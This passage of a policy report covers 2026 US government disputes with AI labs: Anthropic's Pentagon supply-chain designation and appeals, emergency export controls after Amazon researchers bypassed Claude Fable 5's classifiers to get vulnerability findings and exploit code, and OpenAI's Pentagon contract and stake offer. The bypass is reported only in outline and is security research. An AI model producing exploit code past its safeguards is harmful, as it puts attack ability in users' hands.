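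The difference in wording between the two laws helped the government. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so officials did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. The majority found ample support for the officials' view that Claude posed such a risk.

The majority's reasoning focused on Claude's training. Anthropic trains its models to follow a set of principles and to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological weapons. The majority noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. It reasoned that, after the argument over the overseas operation, the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed.

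Lin had viewed similar evidence very differently. In the incident her ruling discussed, a public-health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. She also stressed that the two disputed limits were only contractual, because Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the Pentagon's systems.

Both courts had a point. Anthropic could not enforce the contract remotely, but no contract can guarantee that a model will never refuse a task it was trained to avoid. If the majority's reasoning stands, a lab's safety training can count as evidence that its product is a supply-chain risk. This could affect other developers, since they also train their models to refuse some requests. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a technology trade group that had supported Anthropic,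 warned that the ruling left contractors uncertain about what might count as a risk.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more regulation of AI. It rejected the due process claim because section 4713 lets officials delay notice when national security is urgent, and it thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Anthropic (2026) had pointed out in its brief that a determination dated March 3 did not reach it until March 19.

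Henderson read section 4713 more narrowly. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that she thought the law's history showed concern about hostile states, not about a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. Her reading usefully separates a disagreement from a threat. But the words "any person" make it harder to limit the law to foreign enemies, and a domestic company could also supply a product that fails when the military needs it.

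Lin set aside a much broader set of actions, while the D.C. Circuit decided only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, so neither ruling directly cancels the other. But they differ on why officials acted, which is the most important question for the retaliation claim.

### Where the appeals stand

The exclusion under section 4713 has remained in force throughout the case. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The judges were reluctant to manage the military's choice of AI supplier during an active conflict. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon refused in early June to reconsider its decision.

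On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motives, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Anthropic also said the ruling conflicts with earlier decisions on notice. In August the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to respond before listing it as a Chinese military company.

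The court had not acted on the petition by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree to a rehearing. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive branch. Three cases are a small sample, but a 2–1 decision on a new question is a plausible candidate for review.

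In California, the government appealed Lin's temporary order in April. Both sides then agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. It is unclear whether the government has also appealed her August judgment.

For now Anthropic can sell Claude to civilian agencies and private companies, but not for Pentagon work. Since the spring, defence contractors have been able to use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, as MeriTalk explained after the April ruling. The Pentagon may not need the exclusion much longer to stop using Claude. Its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models and expected to move the rest by the end of that month.

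### How much it has cost Anthropic

Several agencies cut off Claude within hours of Trump's order, and the office responsible for US nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. More than 100 business customers asked Anthropic what the designation meant for them, and investors raised similar concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to defence.

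Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would eliminate 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. In April, however, the D.C. Circuit described the danger as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company".

The company's results show no large loss. The prospectus figures imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, roughly half of it in the third quarter. Amazon marked up its Anthropic preferred stock by billions of dollars in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

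But these figures do not prove that Anthropic exaggerated. Its estimate assumed that the government would enforce everything, including the ban on commercial activity, and Lin blocked that ban less than a month after Hegseth announced it. She gave little weight to the company's later growth for the same reason. The figures also do not show how much faster Anthropic might have grown without the dispute. The company's prospectus still warned that it could lose revenue and customers because of government actions, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

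The court order may therefore have protected Anthropic's relationship with its investors as much as its sales. The hyperscalers had been willing to ignore a direct instruction from one of their customers for about three weeks, and without the order they would have had to keep ignoring it, possibly for months.

### The June memo on military models

In June 2026 the White House addressed the fear of interference more directly with a presidential memo. According to Constantin, the memo barred suppliers from disabling, degrading or modifying an AI model that US forces depend on unless the government approved first.

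The rule addresses much the same danger that Michael described in March, but without labeling any company a security risk. It would also apply to suppliers that have accepted all lawful uses. If the rule works, it weakens the argument that the Pentagon has to exclude a lab to stop that lab from tampering with its models.

It could also make some safety commitments harder to keep. A lab might discover after a sale that its model gives dangerously wrong advice in rare situations, and its own policy might require it to withdraw the model or add a safeguard. If military users depended on that model, the lab would apparently need permission before doing either. Officials might agree at once, or they might decide that a flawed model was better than none during a war.

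The memo has less effect on limits that a lab sets before it signs a contract. Anthropic had set its two limits beforehand, and the company said it could not alter Claude on the Pentagon's systems anyway. The rule would more tightly constrain a lab that runs its models on its own computers and updates them often, since even a routine safety improvement could count as a modification.

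## Amazon's warning and the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic's models

In February 2026 the Pentagon punished Anthropic for refusing to drop two safety limits. In June other officials decided that the company was not being careful enough. They forced it to take its two newest models offline after Amazon, one of its largest shareholders, told the officials about a way to bypass one model's safeguards.

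### What officials already feared

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small number of trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. It offered Fable 5 to the public, with much stronger safeguards.

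Some of those safeguards are classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests and answers. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company deliberately made them block many harmless requests too, so a small gap in the safeguards would be unlikely to give users anything dangerous.

Officials had begun to distrust Anthropic before the launch. They had approved the company's list of 111 organisations that would get access to an earlier version of Mythos. Anthropic later said it had added about 50 more, according to a Washington Post report cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). One of the additions was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

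Officials told Axios that the White House had also threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic said the company cut off the telecoms firm without any such threat. Either way, officials already had export controls in mind when Amazon's warning came.

### June 11 and 12

Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 found a way to get information that its safeguards should have blocked. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the company promptly notified Anthropic.

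On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about another subject. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because cyberattacks could threaten the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and stressed that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading labs' models.

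The table lists the main events of Friday, June 12, in Eastern Time. Its sources are Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Time | Event | Who described it |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | Bessent, the national cyber director Sean Cairncross, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others meet to discuss Fable 5 | Administration officials |
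| About noon | Officials first ask to speak to Amodei | A person close to Anthropic |
| 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" | An Anthropic source |
| By about 1:15 p.m. | Amodei is on the phone with senior officials, in what officials describe as the first of three calls | A person close to Anthropic; officials |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department imposing export controls | Anthropic |
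| About 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |

On the calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and that officials had misunderstood the risk. The officials urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. According to Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), he asked for more time and information but made no commitment, and Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

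At President Trump's direction, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also called Amodei to warn him that the letter was coming. After reading it, Amodei realised that he would effectively have to take the models offline, and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The letter restricted only foreigners' access, but if this account is right, the government intended the models to go offline for everyone.

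### Where the accounts conflict

It is unclear how far Amazon acted on its own initiative. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions told Cai and Haslett that the company was responding to a government request for feedback, whereas Herrera and Nolan's sources say Jassy raised the matter himself. Both accounts could be true if the request was the White House officials' suggestion that he speak to Bessent. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon* that it was also unclear whether the White House had asked Amazon to test the model.

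Amazon may not have been the only company to complain. Axios reported that at least five others, which it did not name, contacted senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. Herrera and Nolan do not mention these companies in their longer account, published several days later. The companies may have found problems themselves or only repeated Amazon's concerns.

The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to cooperate. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that he refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. Neither side disputes that Anthropic kept the model online until the letter arrived. The company complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence, but by that evening it had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for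 the order.

Anthropic says the government had explicitly approved Fable 5's release. A source close to the company made a weaker claim, telling Axios that Anthropic had notified officials of the launch several times and they had not objected. Officials say Anthropic knew that someone could get past the safeguards and released the model anyway.

There is another possible reason for the controls. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never raised this suspicion with the company, and officials have published no evidence for it.

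### How serious the flaw was

Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested less capable models and found that its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

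Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. On June 14, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

The government has published much less than Anthropic. Officials said they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof", and Sacks compared the result to a working cyber weapon. The officials may have relied on classified information. The public evidence better supports Anthropic's view of this flaw, because the company named the models that could do the same things and others can repeat its tests.

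Officials had a stronger argument that did not depend on this flaw. Only the safeguards stopped the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release. Amazon had found a gap in those safeguards within two days of the launch, and other gaps might have been worse. Anthropic replied that nobody had found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. It also said that perfect safeguards were probably impossible for any developer, so a government that demanded them would halt every new release.

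### How export control reached a hosted model

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the rules on exporting sensitive goods, software and technology. It can send one company an "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The letter takes effect immediately, without public notice or a chance to comment.

The department has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. According to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before providing either model to any foreign country or "foreign person", wherever that person was. Breaking the order could lead to civil and criminal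 penalties.

The export rules define a foreign person as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign person in Chicago or New York, the rules count this as a "deemed export" to the country the person comes from.

Suppose a French student in Chicago asks Fable 5 to check an essay. Under the government's interpretation, Anthropic would need an export licence before the model could answer, although the student's American neighbour could use it without one. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell the two apart in real time, and blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have stopped the student from using the model. The company therefore cut off everyone, including its own staff.

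It is far from clear that using a model over the internet is an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might try to control.

| What the government controls | Who loses access | How well the export rules fit |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the numbers that make up the model | Foreign employees who work with the weights | Well, because anyone with the weights and enough computers can run a copy |
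| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who want those answers | Arguably, because the rules cover information needed to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the running model | All foreign users | Poorly, because the weights never leave the company's servers |

The June letter attempted the third kind of control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. A Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers. The article also explains that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members doubted that existing law was enough.

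The government's best reply is that foreign labs can collect large numbers of a model's answers and train their own models on them, a method known as distillation. Anthropic has itself complained about Chinese labs doing this. But the same essay points out that engineers can also work backwards from a finished program to its source code, and the rules do not treat sharing the finished program as a deemed export.

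The letter had another legal weakness. It cited a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter applied to foreigners from all countries and did not identify any military-intelligence use. It also cited a law that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies. Four House members from both parties asked in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) whether the department had followed the procedure this law requires and whether it had tested competing models to the same standard.

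Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, which left the legal questions mostly unsettled. The government could try export controls again, and it would not need to pressure a lab's investors because the controls apply to the lab directly.

### How Anthropic got its models back

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but talks ended two days later without agreement. At first Anthropic tried to show that it had already fixed the problem. The NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, judged its changes inadequate and asked for more, according to a US official quoted by Axios.

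On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that their foreign employees could use it too. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, presumably because the government knew who would be using it.

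Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model. The new classifier also interrupts more of customers' harmless coding work. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the classifier gave the public little extra protection.

The company also promised to:

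- give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- tell officials quickly about significant bypasses and misuse;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- work with the government and other labs on a shared, voluntary testing standard.

Some of this continued nearly two years of earlier cooperation. Anthropic did not publicly promise to wait for permission before releasing a model. But Lutnick's letter of June 26, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" without explaining what "releases" means. Anthropic may have given officials more say over its releases than its own list suggests.

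Amazon helped with the technical work. Anthropic says the two companies reviewed the report and the evidence together. Herrera and Nolan reported that Amazon had stepped back from the negotiations with the government, and there is no public sign that it argued for lifting the controls.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft are also helping Anthropic draft a common scale for rating bypasses. Ratings would depend on how much new ability a bypass gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easily others could find it. A lab and a government could then at least argue about the same questions. But the companies writing the scale own or sell the models it would apply to, so officials may not want to rely on it alone.

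### A voluntary framework that may work as licensing

On June 2, ten days before the letter, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, the government would develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, and the NSA's director would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

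Developers could then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom they would select with officials. The public might have to wait longer than 30 days, since the release to partners comes first. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval of new models.

Agencies had 60 days to design this framework, and Anthropic released Fable 5 after seven days. Officials later complained that the company had failed to "honor" the order, but there was no finished process for it to follow yet.

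Critics on the left and right have since argued that the voluntary system is compulsory in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both cited OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to offer it to everyone on June 26, but limited it to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. An official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration.

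"De facto licensing" seems a fair description of this for the few most capable models, even though OpenAI agreed to the delay and no law obliged it to. Heath argued in Just Security that courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no basis in statute. But that protects a lab only if it is willing to sue, and a lab that has just watched a competitor lose its best product for 18 days may prefer to wait a few weeks for approval.

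Labs could fare better under a formal licensing law, because it could set published standards and deadlines and give them a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but did not publish it, and the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner noted that it was still unclear who had seen the framework and whether it prevented labs from sharing models with foreign governments.

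Anthropic does not object to government control in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. In June, the company objected that officials had acted without a fair process or adequate evidence.

### Why Amazon told the government

Jassy's conversation with Bessent is well documented, but his reasons can only be inferred. Amazon has not explained its motives. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask large cloud providers about security risks and that the company does not share the details.

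The simplest explanation for Amazon's warning is responsible disclosure. Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, and Jassy told Bessent that the problem was not confined to one lab. However, security researchers usually give a company time to fix a flaw before they tell others, and Anthropic had two days at most. Bessent does not directly oversee AI testing, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), so he was an odd choice if Amazon just wanted a technical assessment. But White House officials had sent Jassy to him.

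Commercial rivalry is a weaker explanation. Amazon develops its own models, and The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* called it unusual for a major investor to report its own portfolio company. But Amazon also owns a large part of Anthropic, rents it computers and sells its models, so it stood to lose money if Fable 5 went offline. A warning about every lab's models would also have been a poor way to hurt one competitor.

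Amazon has large public contracts and may have wanted to protect its standing with the government. If criminals had exploited a flaw that Amazon knew about but had not reported, officials might have blamed Amazon as well as Anthropic. Amazon's decision to stay out of the later negotiations fits this explanation. So does the claim that officials had asked for its views, because an evasive answer would have been risky.

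Amazon probably acted out of both caution about security and concern for its own position. Jassy could have had both motives without wanting the models taken offline. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether he expected export controls, although he almost certainly knew how poor Anthropic's relations with the administration were. Neither Jassy nor Bessent has said publicly what Jassy asked him to do.

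### When an investor's warning pushes a lab toward caution

In the Pentagon dispute, the government threatened Anthropic's ties to its investors and suppliers to make it accept fewer limits. In June 2026, information from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, led officials to demand a more cautious release, while Anthropic judged the risk to be small. There is no sign that officials threatened Amazon this time.

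Anthropic resisted the informal request but obeyed the legal order the same evening. It had refused to give up its two limits on military use under much longer pressure. The June order carried criminal penalties, but Anthropic could also reverse its compliance later. The company could take a model offline for repairs without abandoning a principle, and it had already accepted that governments should sometimes be able to stop a release.

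A government that acts on an investor's warning needs enough expertise to check it, because the investor has its own interests. The government also needs labs to keep talking to it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the June order could discourage labs from being open with officials about future models.

Labs might also tell their investors less, but that would not have helped Anthropic in June, because Amazon's researchers found the flaw in a product already on sale to the public. Amazon's standing as an investor and supplier mattered more than special access. Its chief executive could reach a cabinet secretary within a day, and officials believed him partly because, as Sacks put it, the source was a "trusted partner" of both sides.

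## OpenAI's backers, its Pentagon contract and its offer of shares to the government

OpenAI has had fewer open conflicts with the US government than Anthropic. It agreed to a Pentagon contract within hours of Anthropic's refusal, delayed a model in June 2026 when officials asked it to, and discussed giving the government 5% of its shares.

### From one cloud supplier to several

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, the same legal form as Anthropic's. Microsoft (2025) valued its stake of roughly 27% at about $135 billion, though new investors have probably reduced that percentage since. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the business, held about 26% and appoints the directors, so Microsoft cannot choose the board.

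State governments helped shape this structure. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated with OpenAI for 18 months before letting the change go ahead. The terms Delaware obtained require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide safety and security questions. OpenAI has no equivalent of the special share that Anthropic's founders own. PitchBook (2026) noted that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has no disclosed shares, although he is the only executive on both the company's board and the Foundation's.

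Microsoft was once OpenAI's only major cloud supplier. It later had a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer it the chance to supply new computing capacity before turning to anyone else. Microsoft gave up that right in October 2025, and Microsoft (2026) announced further changes in April.

| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Runs through 2032, and is exclusive until OpenAI achieves artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Runs through 2032, but is no longer exclusive |
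| Sales through other clouds | Developers' access to the models runs on Microsoft's cloud, with an exception for US national-security customers | OpenAI can sell every product on any cloud, but normally launches on Microsoft's first |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | Continue until an expert panel confirms AGI | Continue through 2030, up to a fixed total |
| Computing | OpenAI buys another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |

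The payments are 20% of OpenAI's revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. The total is not public.

Amazon is now a major backer too. According to the news site index.vn, it agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract for Amazon's cloud services. OpenAI also had a deal with Google's cloud business before the April changes (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). In 2025, Oracle reportedly signed a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. Other large investors include the Japanese technology group SoftBank, the chipmaker Nvidia and Abu Dhabi's MGX.

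A government would once have needed to press only Microsoft to cut OpenAI off from computing power. It would now have to press several companies, although a ban like the one Hegseth announced against Anthropic could still reach most of them at once. Amazon now has billions of dollars invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it has less to lose if either one falls out with the government, because customers who leave one may well go to the other.

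Microsoft has more reason to defend OpenAI. OpenAI accounted for $24.1 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2026, or about 70% of its AI sales, according to Newsquawk's *Microsoft (MSFT) says AI sales mostly come from OpenAI, according to disclosures*. The $24.1 billion is about 7% of the $331.8 billion in total revenue in Microsoft's annual report. OpenAI also depends on Microsoft. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO* reported that OpenAI warned in a document for investors that it could suffer if Microsoft changed or ended the partnership.

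Microsoft's licence could also matter for safety because, under the October 2025 terms, it covers model weights and the code for running and adjusting them. If OpenAI refused to let an agency use a model for some purpose, the agency could in theory ask Microsoft for the same model. The published terms do not show whether Microsoft would have to apply OpenAI's limits. Anthropic's investors are not known to have a comparable licence.

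### The contract signed after Anthropic's refusal

On February 27, 2026, a few hours after Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, he and Altman announced an agreement in principle to use OpenAI's models instead, according to Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. The next day, OpenAI published parts of the contract in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it had previously stayed out of classified work because it did not think its safeguards were ready.

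OpenAI says it has three red lines for military work: the Pentagon may not use its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a social credit system. The first two closely resemble Anthropic's limits.

The contract is more permissive than that list suggests. It allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes", which is almost exactly what Anthropic had refused to accept. The published text bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The original wording also ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, but defined this by reference to existing law.

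After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two clauses to their contract on March 2. The first bars intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and nationals. The second clarifies that this includes deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial sources. OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. It said the Pentagon had affirmed this, but did not publish contract language for it. The Intercept (2026) wrote that the company's changing explanations that week had only raised more questions.

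If the Pentagon bought phone-location records for a million Americans and asked a model to identify everyone who attended a protest, Anthropic's limit on mass surveillance would forbid the search even if the purchase was legal. Under OpenAI's original wording, officials could have argued that the search was lawful and therefore allowed. The March clauses make that argument much harder. But because they ban only intentional surveillance, officials might still get around them by saying that they were looking for foreign agents and had not deliberately tracked Americans.

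### Contract wording and technical control

OpenAI argues that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were, because it does not rely on the contract alone. It runs the models in the cloud and controls the filters and other protections around them, which it calls its safety stack. It can update the classifiers that look for forbidden uses, and its engineers with security clearances work alongside the government. If the Pentagon breaks the contract, OpenAI can end it.

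This is an advantage over Anthropic's arrangement, at least on paper, because OpenAI has more chance of noticing a breach. Anthropic had stricter wording but no technical means of enforcing it on the Pentagon's systems.

OpenAI's claim that cloud access alone rules out autonomous weapons is less certain. The company reasons that such weapons would need a model on board, which the contract does not allow. But a drone with a reliable connection could in principle receive its targets from a model in a data centre. The classifiers and engineers would then have to catch the misuse, and the engineers might disagree with officials about whether Pentagon policy required human control in that case.

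OpenAI also says the contract holds the Pentagon to the surveillance and weapons rules in force when the contract was signed, so officials could not loosen the limits by rewriting a policy. However, the excerpts OpenAI published specify a dated version of only one rule, the Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons. The phrase about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without giving a date. Other parts of the contract, which are not public, may settle whether later changes to those rules would apply.

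The Pentagon's Emil Michael had warned that Anthropic might alter Claude during an operation. The Pentagon nonetheless accepted a very similar risk from OpenAI, which openly reserved the right to run and update safeguards around its models. Officials may have trusted OpenAI more, or they may have cared less about technical control than about who decides which uses are acceptable. The June 2026 presidential memo may since have weakened OpenAI's position, because adding a stricter classifier could now require the government's approval.

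### Whether investors influenced the contract

There is no public evidence that investors pushed OpenAI to sign the Pentagon contract. OpenAI said it signed because the military needs good AI models to face growing threats, and because it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It also told officials not to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and asked them to offer every lab the same terms.

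OpenAI announced Amazon's investment in the same month, but the timing alone is very weak evidence of a link between the investment and the Pentagon contract. Amazon has large military contracts and would presumably prefer its partners to get on with the Pentagon, but it had already invested in Anthropic, which was refusing the Pentagon's terms. Companies also usually negotiate investments of this size for weeks or months.

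Microsoft had a more direct effect on OpenAI's military sales. Its exclusive rights had restricted which clouds could carry OpenAI's models. In the October 2025 agreement, four months before the Pentagon contract, Microsoft removed this commercial obstacle by letting OpenAI give US national-security customers access to the models on any cloud. The agreement did not settle whether OpenAI should take such work or on what conditions.

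The government's treatment of Anthropic may have influenced OpenAI more than any investor did. OpenAI could see the consequences of refusing, and a large customer suddenly needed a new supplier. The published record doesn't show whether OpenAI would have obtained firmer limits in calmer circumstances.

### The offer of a 5% stake

Altman has discussed a government stake with the Trump administration since 2025, according to WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026). In April 2026, OpenAI published a policy paper proposing a public wealth fund that would give citizens a share in the growth AI produces.

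The idea attracted more attention in June, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a much larger version. His bill would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold the shares and have votes and board seats. His office valued the fund at $7 trillion, enough for an annual dividend of $1,000 for every American, according to Tom's Hardware. A few days later, when asked about public stakes in AI companies, President Trump said it would be "a beautiful thing" (quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026)).

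On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The Next Web (2026) calculated that the stake would be worth about $42.6 billion at the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. Altman had reportedly raised the idea with Trump, Lutnick and Bessent. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted other US labs to give similar stakes, but that it was unclear whether they would agree.

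The shares might go into the wealth fund or into "Trump accounts", investment accounts that the government has set up for children. The reports do not mention voting rights, a board seat or access to information, which would largely determine how much influence the government gained. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) cites a person familiar with the talks who described them as very preliminary, and says a deal would probably need an act of Congress. The White House did not immediately comment. There has been no public sign of an agreement since.

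OpenAI had other reasons to want the government's goodwill. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, as O'Brien (2026) reported in June, and officials were still deciding when it could release GPT-5.6 widely. Altman had called that process not quite "optimal". An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked like a "political move" to win favour with the administration. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, one speaker suggested that Altman might be trying to secure government contracts. Both are guesses about his motives, and he may also believe in the plan, since OpenAI had published a version of it months earlier.

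### The golden share in US Steel

The Trump administration already has stakes or similar rights in roughly 20 companies, according to a Cato Institute estimate cited in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The government's terms for two of these holdings are very different.

In June 2025, the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel for $14.9 billion. President Biden had blocked the purchase on national-security grounds, and Trump allowed it only after the companies signed a national security agreement, another name for a mitigation agreement. As part of the deal, the government received a golden share, which gives it vetoes whatever its economic stake. US Steel needs the president or his representative to consent before it can:

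- cut the investment that Nippon Steel promised;
- change its name or move its headquarters from Pittsburgh;
- reincorporate outside the United States;
- move production or jobs abroad;
- buy competing businesses in the United States;
- take certain decisions on closing plants, trade, labour and foreign supplies.

The government can also appoint an independent director. It can use any of these rights without owning a large stake in the company or winning a shareholder vote.

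In September 2025, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick reportedly told its chief executive that the government would use its golden share to block the move. An official with a formal veto may need only a phone call to change a company's plans, and outsiders may never hear of it.

### The stake in Intel

Intel is an American company, so CFIUS could not impose conditions on its ownership. Instead, the government agreed in August 2025 to buy 9.9% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. It would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, below the market price. The money came from grants the government had already awarded to Intel but not yet paid out, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chipmaking.

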